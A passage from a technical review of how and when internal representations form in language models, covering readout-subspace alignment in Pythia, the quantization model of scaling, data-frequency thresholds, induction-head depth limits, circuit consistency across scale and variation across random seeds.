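2. Measure the distances between the activations for different inputs at one layer, first using all dimensions and then using only the readout subspace. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.
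3. Do the same for 100 random subspaces with k dimensions each.
4. Subtract the average random correlation from the readout correlation, and divide by the standard deviation of the random ones.

The result is a z-score, which is zero if the readout subspace reflects the layer's distances no better than a random subspace does. The ten models scored between 9 and 24 at their best layers, so each had at least one layer whose geometry fitted the output matrix far better than chance.

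During training, the late layers of models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost their alignment, even though the loss kept improving. The late layers stayed aligned throughout training in models with a width of 2,048 or more. Xu traced the decline to a few dominant directions that had moved out of the readout subspace. Removing these directions from the activations of small models restored the alignment. In Xu's account, limited capacity forces a trade-off in small models, and the dominant directions mask the predictive structure without destroying it.

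A few directions can have this effect because squared distances add up over perpendicular directions. A direction with 93% of the variance also accounts for 93% of the average squared distance between activations. If it lies outside the readout subspace, distances within that subspace will be only weakly related to overall distances. A random subspace usually includes a small part of the dominant direction, so it still reflects the overall distances. The readout subspace can then score worse than a random one, even if the remaining 7% is perfectly arranged for prediction.

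Such dominance does occur in small Pythia models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the share of variance along the largest principal component at each layer of the 160-million-parameter model, measured on about 66,000 activations:

| Layer | Trained model | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
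| 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| 11 (last) | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The dominant direction comes from training, and it has almost no weight by the time the vector reaches the output matrix. It is unclear whether this is one of the directions that Xu removed. The massive activations discussed earlier are a plausible source of both the dominant direction and the removed ones, but they also occur in much larger models, so their presence alone couldn't explain a difference between narrow and wide models.

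Xu's small models have the structure, but a distance-based score doesn't detect it, so the result is not an example of the ignored feature in the toy model. Their predictions also keep improving while the score falls, which suggests that the loss of alignment doesn't stop them from using what they represent.

The design of the Pythia family gives some support to the split between narrow and wide models. The narrower 410-million-parameter model loses its alignment, while the wider 1-billion and 1.4-billion models keep it. Depth can't explain this difference, because the 410-million model has more layers than the 1-billion model and as many as the 1.4-billion one. The learning rate can't explain it either, because Biderman and colleagues used the same one for the 410-million and 1-billion models. Parameter count and final loss could explain it, because they change together with width.

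No Pythia model has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, and only three of the seven have a width of 1,024 or less. PolyPythias adds random seeds only for models with up to 410 million parameters, so it can be used to measure how much the result varies between seeds in narrow models but not in wide ones. The z-score measures the difference from chance in units of the variation between random subspaces, and that variation can depend on width, so comparing one model's score at different points in training is safer than comparing the scores of different models.

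Other work on representation geometry gives the split little direct support. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the effective dimensionality of activations in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion. They found the same sequence of three phases in models on both sides of Xu's boundary. This need not contradict Xu, who found that neither measures of this kind nor loss curves reveal the split. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) compares features with the unembedding matrix during training and finds a failure in the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that doesn't occur in the 410-million one. Both models are on the narrow side of Xu's boundary, so at least some differences in alignment between models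 don't fall at that boundary.

The output matrix can also change for reasons other than model size. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the matrix's effective number of dimensions depended on training choices such as batch size, while that of the final activations hardly varied. All Pythia models use the same batch size, so batch size can't explain differences between them. But the figure of 2,048 may not apply to models trained differently.

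In November 2026 Xu replaced the preprint with a different study, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Its main text includes neither the alignment score nor the width split, but it bears on the score because the score relies on the directions the output matrix amplifies most. Xu studied the 5% of directions it amplifies least, again in seven Pythia models, and also in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. For 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the final activation's component along these directions with its average and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

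The replacement moved the token scores less than random changes did, but in all ten models it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. This is because a prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", the choice may be between "cup" and "glass", and a small shift between their scores changes the probabilities more than a large shift among thousands of implausible words. The weakly amplified directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

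A readout subspace made of the most amplified directions leaves out these directions, so a layer's alignment score may not reflect whether the layer keeps the distinctions that decide the next token. Xu studied only the final activation this time, so the importance of these directions in earlier layers, where the small models lost their alignment, remains untested.

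## Frequency in the training data

A model large enough to represent a pattern may still fail to learn it if the pattern is rare in the training text. Each batch of text changes the parameters a little, so a pattern that appears in few batches causes few changes, and the batches in between can undo them. A small model also lowers its loss more by using its parameters for common patterns than for rare ones. A model may therefore need more data, more parameters or both to represent a rare pattern.

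### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into an explanation of scaling laws. (Their "quantization" has nothing to do with rounding activations to 8 bits.) They assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. If we sort the skills by how often they are useful, a random token needs the k-th skill with probability

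p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Models learn the skills in this order. If every missing skill adds the same amount to the loss on the tokens that need it, a model with the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

Σ k^−(α+1), summed over k > n, ≈ n^−α / α

If each skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C skills, and its remaining loss falls as N^−α.

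Take α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia family, and suppose that each skill needs 10,000 parameters. Skill number 10,000 then appears at 100 million parameters:

| Parameters | Skills learned | How often text needs the rarest of them | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | once in 22,000 tokens | 100% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | once in 270,000 tokens | 83% |
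| 1 billion | 100,000 | once in 3.3 million tokens | 68% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | once in 40 million tokens | 56% |

As in the earlier models of dictionaries and superposition, each skill arrives abruptly but contributes too little to disturb the smooth loss curve.

Training data can also limit which skills a model learns. If a model learns a skill only when the training text contains at least τ examples of it, the number of skills learned from D tokens is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). If τ is 1,000, skill number 10,000 needs about 270 million tokens, and a model with 100 million parameters won't learn it from less text. In this version, the limits set by model size and data are independent, so every model with room for a skill needs the same number of examples. Michaud and colleagues list this as a weakness, because in practice larger networks learn more from the same data.

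### Assumptions and evidence

The loss follows a power law because the skill frequencies do. The sudden arrival of each skill comes from the assumption that skills are all-or-nothing, and the link between a skill's rank and a number of parameters depends on the assumption that every skill needs the same number of parameters. The assumption that all skills reduce the loss equally matters less, since Michaud and colleagues found that several alternatives also give exact or approximate power laws.

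The researchers first tested the model on an artificial task. A network received 100 random bits and the number of one of 500 subtasks, and had to compute whether the sum of three of the bits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved at a particular network size or amount of data, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but they built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

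Language models fit this pattern less well. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at a single model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills. They also concede that learning may instead be gradual, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

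"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the skills themselves by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similar the smallest Pythia model's gradients were on them. If the groups are skills, a log-log plot of their sizes against rank should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is a very weak test, because that range is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which means doubling a model's size could remove anywhere from 3% to 26% of the remaining loss.

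Larger experiments give the stepwise picture more support. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did over 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a single token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short interval and then stayed flat again. They reproduced the slope of the total loss curve along training steps, data and model size by combining the positions of these drops with their average shape. In their examples from three runs with different random seeds, the same token's loss fell at a similar time, so the drops are less likely to be noise. But they fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that has one drop of adjustable steepness. Such a curve can fit a fairly gradual change, and it can't represent the several improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw on most tokens.

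Skills may also depend on one another. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learns skills one after another, so when it learns a skill depends on the skills that come before it instead of the skill's own frequency. The same power law of frequencies then gives an exponent of α instead of α/(α+1) for loss against training steps. For α = 0.083, the exponents are 0.083 and 0.077, which would be hard to tell apart in a real training run.

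A smooth power law is weak evidence for quanta, because other theories also predict one. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics of text to predict how loss falls as training data grows: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no free parameters and matches how loss falls in GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models trained on two datasets.

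### Co-occurrence and linear relations

The quantization model concerns skills rather than directions in activation space. Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected frequency to linear representations more directly in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, but excluded one of the 25 from the analysis.

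Their method comes from earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject ("France") in an intermediate layer, and o the final activation from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). A linear relational embedding approximates the layers in between by

o ≈ βWs + b

W is the average Jacobian over a handful of example subjects. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of o changes when one coordinate of s changes slightly. The approximation also adds a constant b, and β scales up the part that depends on the subject. If a single W works for countries in general, the model represents the relation linearly.

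The researchers test this by editing the subject's activation, s. To change the answer for France from Paris to Rome, they subtract the activation for Paris from the activation for Rome, run the difference backwards through W, and add the result to s. The causality score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer.

Causality was high for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. Mean causality exceeded 0.9 at these numbers of co-occurrences:

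| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The relationship held throughout training, so it isn't limited to finished, capable models. But neither frequency nor knowing the answers is sufficient. A model correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to, but causality was only 44%.

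The larger OLMo model needs fewer than half as many co-occurrences as the smaller one. GPT-J needs fewer still despite being slightly smaller than OLMo-7B, so size can't be the only influence. GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus, and Merullo and colleagues counted co-occurrences in the whole corpus for GPT-J but in the training batches for OLMo. The same count is also a lower frequency in a larger corpus. One thousand occurrences are 2.5 per billion tokens in a corpus of 400 billion tokens, but 0.5 per billion in a corpus of 2 trillion. The counts also depend on the cut-off of 0.9. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, and three models are too few to establish a law.

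Later work suggests other influences. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted the same kind of map to 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The map reproduced the model's own answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They also measured how highly the model ranks that answer when told only that the subject "is known for" something. This ranking, which uses no information about the relation, predicted the map's success with a rank correlation of 0.74. The answer's frequency as a word did not predict the map's success.

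This need not conflict with the co-occurrence result, since a capital that often appears next to its country is likely to become something the country is known for. But some scores are high because many of the answers start with the same token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with the token "University", which a map can reproduce without representing which university it was.

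The Jacobian method may also miss linear structure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps from subjects to the output embeddings of their answers, using many more examples per relation, and found linear encoding where the earlier test had reported none. So the counts in the table are the frequencies at which the Jacobian method detects linear structure, which could form earlier.

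A model can also represent a rare feature in a form that no linear method would find. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a small autoencoder with 800 hidden dimensions on the words in natural text. By the paper's test, the 522 most frequent words had linear representations, while 4,073 others had nonlinear ones.

### Experiments that set the frequency

The co-occurrence study couldn't rule out that frequent relations are also simpler or easier to test. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting invented material into the training text as often as they choose.

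Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of each mixture. As model size increased, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero and then rose quickly to above 60%. This rise happened at a smaller model size when biographies made up more of the mixture. The jump also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so exact-answer scoring doesn't explain it.

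For a model of fixed size, accuracy jumped once biographies passed a certain share of the training text. The 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the researchers trained the model on 512 billion tokens, enough for it to see each biography about 3,000 times.

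Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of dividing limited capacity. Let M be a model's capacity, which is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. One more unit of capacity spent on a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the text. If the model's loss on web text falls as A·M^−α, the same unit spent on web text lowers the loss by about αA·M^−(α+1). The best use of capacity is therefore to store the fact only if f exceeds a threshold:

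f_threshold ∝ M^−(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the patterns that reduce the loss most. Extra capacity therefore reduces its loss on web text by less, so storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile.

To test the formula, they gave 100 groups of biographies different frequencies and, going from most to least frequent, found the first group on which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. The frequency of that group was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. The co-occurrence threshold differs by a factor of only 2.2 between the two OLMo models, which differ sevenfold in size. An exponent of 1.15 would give a factor of 9.4. But the first threshold measures recall and the co-occurrence threshold measures a linear map, so there is no reason to expect the same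 exponent.

A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up as much as 30% of its training data. When the researchers kept only a random quarter of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, a model of the same size and architecture reached 23.5% accuracy.

Gu and colleagues measured recall but not representations. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of one of two new tasks at controlled rates. In the first task, 100 arbitrary tokens have a hidden order, and the model has to predict how two of them compare. The second is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The rates ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

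Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also solved pairs they hadn't seen in training. In the models that succeeded at the comparison task, the tokens lay in the hidden order along a single direction in the first layer's residual stream. Huang and colleagues tested for this order in all the models with a linear regression on 50 principal components, so the regression had the same number of weights whatever the model's width. The order became easier to recover as the task became more frequent at a fixed size of 1 billion parameters, and as size increased at a fixed frequency. All the models except the smallest had 16 layers, so depth can't explain the differences among those models. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a feature whose appearance depends on both exposure and size.

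Huang and colleagues think small models learn rare tasks briefly and then forget them, because training on common text overwrites the same parameters. In one test they inserted either one example in every batch or 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The total was the same, but the loss on the task was higher with the longer gaps. They also compared the gradients from ordinary text with the direction that would improve performance on the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model the two overlapped erratically, with an average cosine of 0.10, while in the 1-billion-parameter model they were almost perpendicular. Some of this difference may come from width alone, since random vectors overlap less in more dimensions.

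Learning can depend on a threshold in the training data even when model size is fixed. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on text containing different shares of an artificial comparison task. All the models soon learned a shortcut based on how often entities appeared, but those trained with less than a critical share of the task never learned the correct method.

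The number of exposures at which learning begins varies. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. Training at 4-bit precision raised the number of exposures needed. By contrast, even 3,000 exposures weren't enough for the 70-million-parameter model of Gu and colleagues.

### Exposure and size together

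In these results, each model size has a frequency above which the model learns a pattern, and this threshold is lower for larger models. Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters can learn facts that occur once in 10 million tokens, and that the exponent of 1.15 holds. A fact that occurs once in 2 million tokens then becomes learnable at about 250 million parameters. If the developers double how often it occurs in the training data, this falls to about 135 million. Someone who compared models trained on only one of these two corpora would see an apparent parameter threshold, but its value depends on how often the fact occurs in that corpus.

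If the threshold depended only on parameter count, it would stay at the same model size however often the pattern occurred. The Pythia models can't be used to test this, because they were all trained on the same text and so with the same frequency of each pattern. Researchers would have to train models of at least two sizes on data with at least two frequencies of the pattern, as Gu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did.

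Exposures to a biography are much easier to count than exposures to a general property of text. Nearly every sentence contains information about grammar, so rarity is unlikely to explain why a small model would lack a general direction for grammaticality, though it could explain why a probe misses uncommon kinds of error. It is unclear what should count as an exposure to truth. A model might need statements labeled true or false, or it might need only enough facts to distinguish more reliable texts from less reliable ones. Counting these two kinds of exposure would give very different frequencies.

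## Minimum depth, training time and random seeds

A model may not represent even a common pattern in its training text if it has too few layers, if training ended too early, or if its random starting weights led it to a different solution. The evidence for a minimum number of layers is unusually strong for one structure, the induction head, because it includes a mathematical proof as well as experiments.

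### How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by running a model on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. To qualify, a head has to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's score. Because the sequence is random, the model can't predict the continuation from what it learned in training.

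Take the text "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs" and treat each word as one token. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the residual stream. The activation at "Dursley" now also encodes that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Mrs" searches for a position whose previous token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
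3. The head copies "Dursley" to the final position, which raises its score as the next token.

The same rule works for any A and B, so the model doesn't have to memorize pairs, but the rule can also cause wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the models were better at completing repeated names such as "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

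### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the head that searches for a match has access only to the token at each position and its place in the sequence. The information at "Dursley" doesn't include the fact that "Mrs" came before it. The head can attend from the final "Mrs" to the earlier "Mrs", but copying from there gives "Mrs" again instead of the word that followed.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large a single layer would have to be. If it has h attention heads, width m and p bits of precision per number, and it solves the task for every sequence of n tokens, then

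h · m · p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

where C is a constant. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, with a precision that grows as log n. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the minimum size of a one-layer model but adds only a few bits of precision to a two-layer one.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Suppose Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob wants to know one of them, f_i. Alice doesn't know which one he wants and can't ask, so she has to send at least k bits. Now they build the sequence

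e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

where Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0. The last token is "?", so the correct continuation is whatever followed the earlier "?", which is f_i.

An attention head's output is a weighted average over positions. With one layer, each position's contribution depends on its own token, so Alice can add up the contributions of her tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends Bob her average, which is m numbers, and the total weight of her tokens. Bob combines these with the contributions of his tokens and computes the answer. Alice sends at most C·h·m·p bits in total, and this must be at least k. The argument fails with a second layer because the first layer mixes Alice's tokens with Bob's.

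The theorem describes how the required size grows with the length of the text, and it doesn't rule out one-layer models of ordinary size. With 8 heads, a width of 512 and 16-bit numbers, h·m·p is 65,536. For a text of 2,047 tokens, the bound would be only 1,023 even if C were 1, and the larger C used in the proof lowers it further. In experiments, however, training hasn't found a one-layer solution. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer models on the task but succeeded with two layers.

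The two-layer minimum also depends on the architecture. Olsson and colleagues changed attention so that each head could mix a token's key, the vector used for matching, with the previous token's key. This gives the head direct access to information about the previous token, which otherwise requires an extra layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement in prediction that normally accompanies induction heads, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier in training.

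According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are enough to predict the next token from earlier occurrences of the last k tokens, for any k, so longer patterns don't necessarily need more layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a single layer of fixed size can't check whether brackets are correctly nested in sequences of any length. A harder version of the induction task requires the model to repeat the lookup k times, each time starting from the previous result. For this task, Sanford and colleagues cite a proof that models of limited size need a number of layers that grows with log k, if an unproven conjecture about parallel computation is true.

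Every Pythia model has at least six layers, so the two-layer minimum can't explain any difference within that family. A structure that requires eight successive steps could be missing from the smallest models because they have too few layers, but researchers would have to know the steps to show that this is the cause.

### When induction heads form

A transformer with two layers can form an induction head, but only after some training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in models of many sizes. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when calculated with natural logarithms) in the same period, and then hardly changed.

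In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this advantage. Olsson and colleagues did not run such removal experiments on their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence for those models is only that the timing matches. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in small transformers that learned an artificial task. Early in training, first-layer heads helped the output directly. By the end, cutting this direct path lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, as long as the second-layer heads still received their usual input.

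The token count at which the heads form depends on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added Pythia models, which extended the range to 7 billion. They predicted the start of induction-head formation from B, the number of sequences in a batch, and C, the number of tokens in a sequence:

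number of tokens ≈ e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. When they included model size as a third predictor, it had no significant effect. The formula gives these values:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Tokens seen when heads begin to form | Parameter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 million | 15,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
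| 512 | 1,024 | 407 million | 780 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 820 million | 390 |

With a larger batch, models form induction heads after fewer updates but more tokens. Developers often use larger batches for larger models, so in a comparison at an equal number of tokens, model size could appear to delay induction heads when the batch size is the cause. After only 100 million tokens of training, the models in the second row would have induction heads and those in the third would not, regardless of their number of parameters.

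Two layers and a billion tokens of training were not always enough for induction heads to form. None formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, or when sequences were longer but only 30% of them contained a repeated pair of tokens. With enough repetition, the heads formed, and more repetition made them strengthen faster but did not clearly change when they began to form. Six combinations of batch size and sequence length gave similar results across three random seeds.

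### The same circuits at different sizes

Induction heads are also components of larger circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. They replaced the activations outside a candidate circuit with activations from a misleading input and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

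One of the four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit works in three stages. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group passes this information to the name-mover heads, steering them away from "John" so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, at about the time they learned the task or just before. The last row of the table, which has Pythia's batch size, gives an earlier figure for induction heads, 820 million tokens. But Aoyama and colleagues recorded the start of the rise, and the published Pythia checkpoints around this time are far apart, at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

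Larger models did not always learn the John-and-Mary task faster. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like the 160-million model's. The 70-million model never learned the task. Too few layers is unlikely to be the reason, since the circuit needs about four in sequence (two for an induction head and one for each of the other groups) and this model has six. The model may be too narrow, the solution may be hard to find during training, or the failure may be specific to this one training run.

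The heads that perform each step can change while the method stays the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model kept solving the task. A researcher who tracked only that head would conclude that the model had lost the structure. The circuits also changed more between checkpoints in the two smallest models, so a single checkpoint is a less reliable guide to what those models can do.

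The larger models mostly used the same method as the 160-million-parameter model, although their circuits had more parts and included heads that detect duplicate tokens directly. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one model family and chose tasks simple enough for small models. Their results show that model size need not affect when a common, simple structure appears in training, but they don't cover structures that small models never develop. Since all Pythia models read the same text, the similar timing also fits the theory that models learn patterns in order of frequency.

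### Success and failure across random seeds

Zhao and colleagues found that some training runs succeeded and others failed at the same model size, which may explain many apparent size thresholds. They trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the depth or the width and trained 200 models at each size.

At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when depth varied, and at two attention heads per layer when width varied. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task, though most runs still failed there. As models grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. On a counting task, one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at the sequence lengths they had trained on but failed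 on longer ones.

For a simple example, suppose a successful run scores 90 on some test and a failed run scores 10, and that the probability of success rises with model size:

| Model size | Probability of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 26 | 10 |
| Medium | 40% | 42 | 10 |
| Large | 70% | 66 | 90 |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 34% chance of seeing a jump between medium and large, and a 22% chance of seeing one between small and medium. More than half of such studies would therefore find a clean threshold, but not all at the same size. In another 24%, a smaller model succeeds while a larger one fails. Averaging many runs gives a gradual rise, but applying a cut-off of 50 turns this back into a threshold between medium and large, even though a fifth of the small models have learned the task.

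Researchers therefore need many failed runs to show that a model size is too small. If ten out of ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and if 200 out of 200 fail, the limit is about 1.5%. The ten seeds per size in PolyPythias are enough to detect a structure that forms in half of all runs, but researchers could easily miss one that forms in a tenth.

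The success rate doesn't always rise with size. On the counting task, it fell over a range of widths and then recovered, although the average score of the successful runs kept improving. Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", whereas a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule, so a single run could make the deeper model look much better or much worse than the three-layer ones.

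It is unclear how far this applies to full-sized language models. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained each model further with 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training text, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near 0% and had not learned to give valid answers, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the larger model scored around or above 25%. These results show variation in relearning a removed skill, in models that kept most of what they had learned in their original training. The larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

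These experiments measured only the models' answers and did not examine internal representations. An activation structure could appear more reliably across runs than the ability it supports, or different runs could represent the same information differently. Probing models trained from several seeds at each size would show whether the scores form two clusters or vary around one value. Induction heads seem to be among the more reliable structures, at least in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated.

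### Representations that improve gradually

The representation of the hidden states improved gradually in all 16 of the small transformers that Farrugia-Roberts trained for 10 million steps, so the runs didn't split into successes and failures. The probe's error and the networks' prediction error both fell roughly as a power law, but the experiment doesn't show that better representations caused the better predictions.

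A simple model by Farrugia-Roberts shows how the probe's error could have risen again and then levelled off in his one run of 100 million steps. Suppose the network moves along a straight line towards its final representation, α, and passes the ideal one, β, one unit before it gets there. Its squared distance from β changes like this:

| Distance from α | Squared distance from the ideal β |
|---|---|
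| 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 |

The network gets steadily closer to its own final representation, while the error relative to the ideal falls, rises and then levels off. He worked out this explanation after seeing the rise but before the levelling off, which it correctly predicted. The explanation doesn't fit the measured curve precisely.

All his networks had the same number of parameters, but the long training run suggests that models' ranking can depend on when they are compared. A larger model that went through the same stages faster would score better than a smaller one early on, but could score worse after passing its best point.

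### Features and linguistic structure across checkpoints

Recent studies have followed linguistic features through the training of much larger models. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) used crosscoders, because sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would be hard to compare. Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint can differ. A crosscoder has one set of units for several checkpoints, with separate matrices for each checkpoint to translate activations into units and back. A unit that matters at two checkpoints therefore represents a feature they share.

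The models studied came from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families and had about 1 billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near 50%, the level expected from guessing, after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. It learned agreement with irregular plural subjects by about 1 billion tokens, and agreement across a distracting clause by about 4 billion. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

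To find out which features the models used, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting each unit to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. Some important features early in Pythia's training detected word endings such as "-ists", and later ones tended to be more abstract. A unit for the word piece "man" was important after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but had almost no effect at 4 billion. Other features may have temporarily replaced it, as with the name-mover heads. Because a feature's importance can change during training, comparing checkpoints or model sizes at only one moment could wrongly suggest that one of them doesn't use the feature.

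Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared both training time and size. They used a structural probe, which finds a linear map B so that the squared distance between two words' activations,

‖(x₁ − x₂)B‖²

matches a distance from linguistics. For syntax, this is the number of links between two words in the sentence's grammatical tree. For word meaning, it is the number of steps between two nouns in WordNet, a network in which "dog" lies below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

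Syntax scores levelled off at a fairly small size. The best layer scored 0.81 in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.82 in Llama 2 with 13 billion. Scores for word meaning rose with model size across the Pythia models tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where the best layer reached 0.29. They levelled off in the two Llama 2 models, where the larger, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.41. During the training of a single Pythia model, both scores rose gradually.

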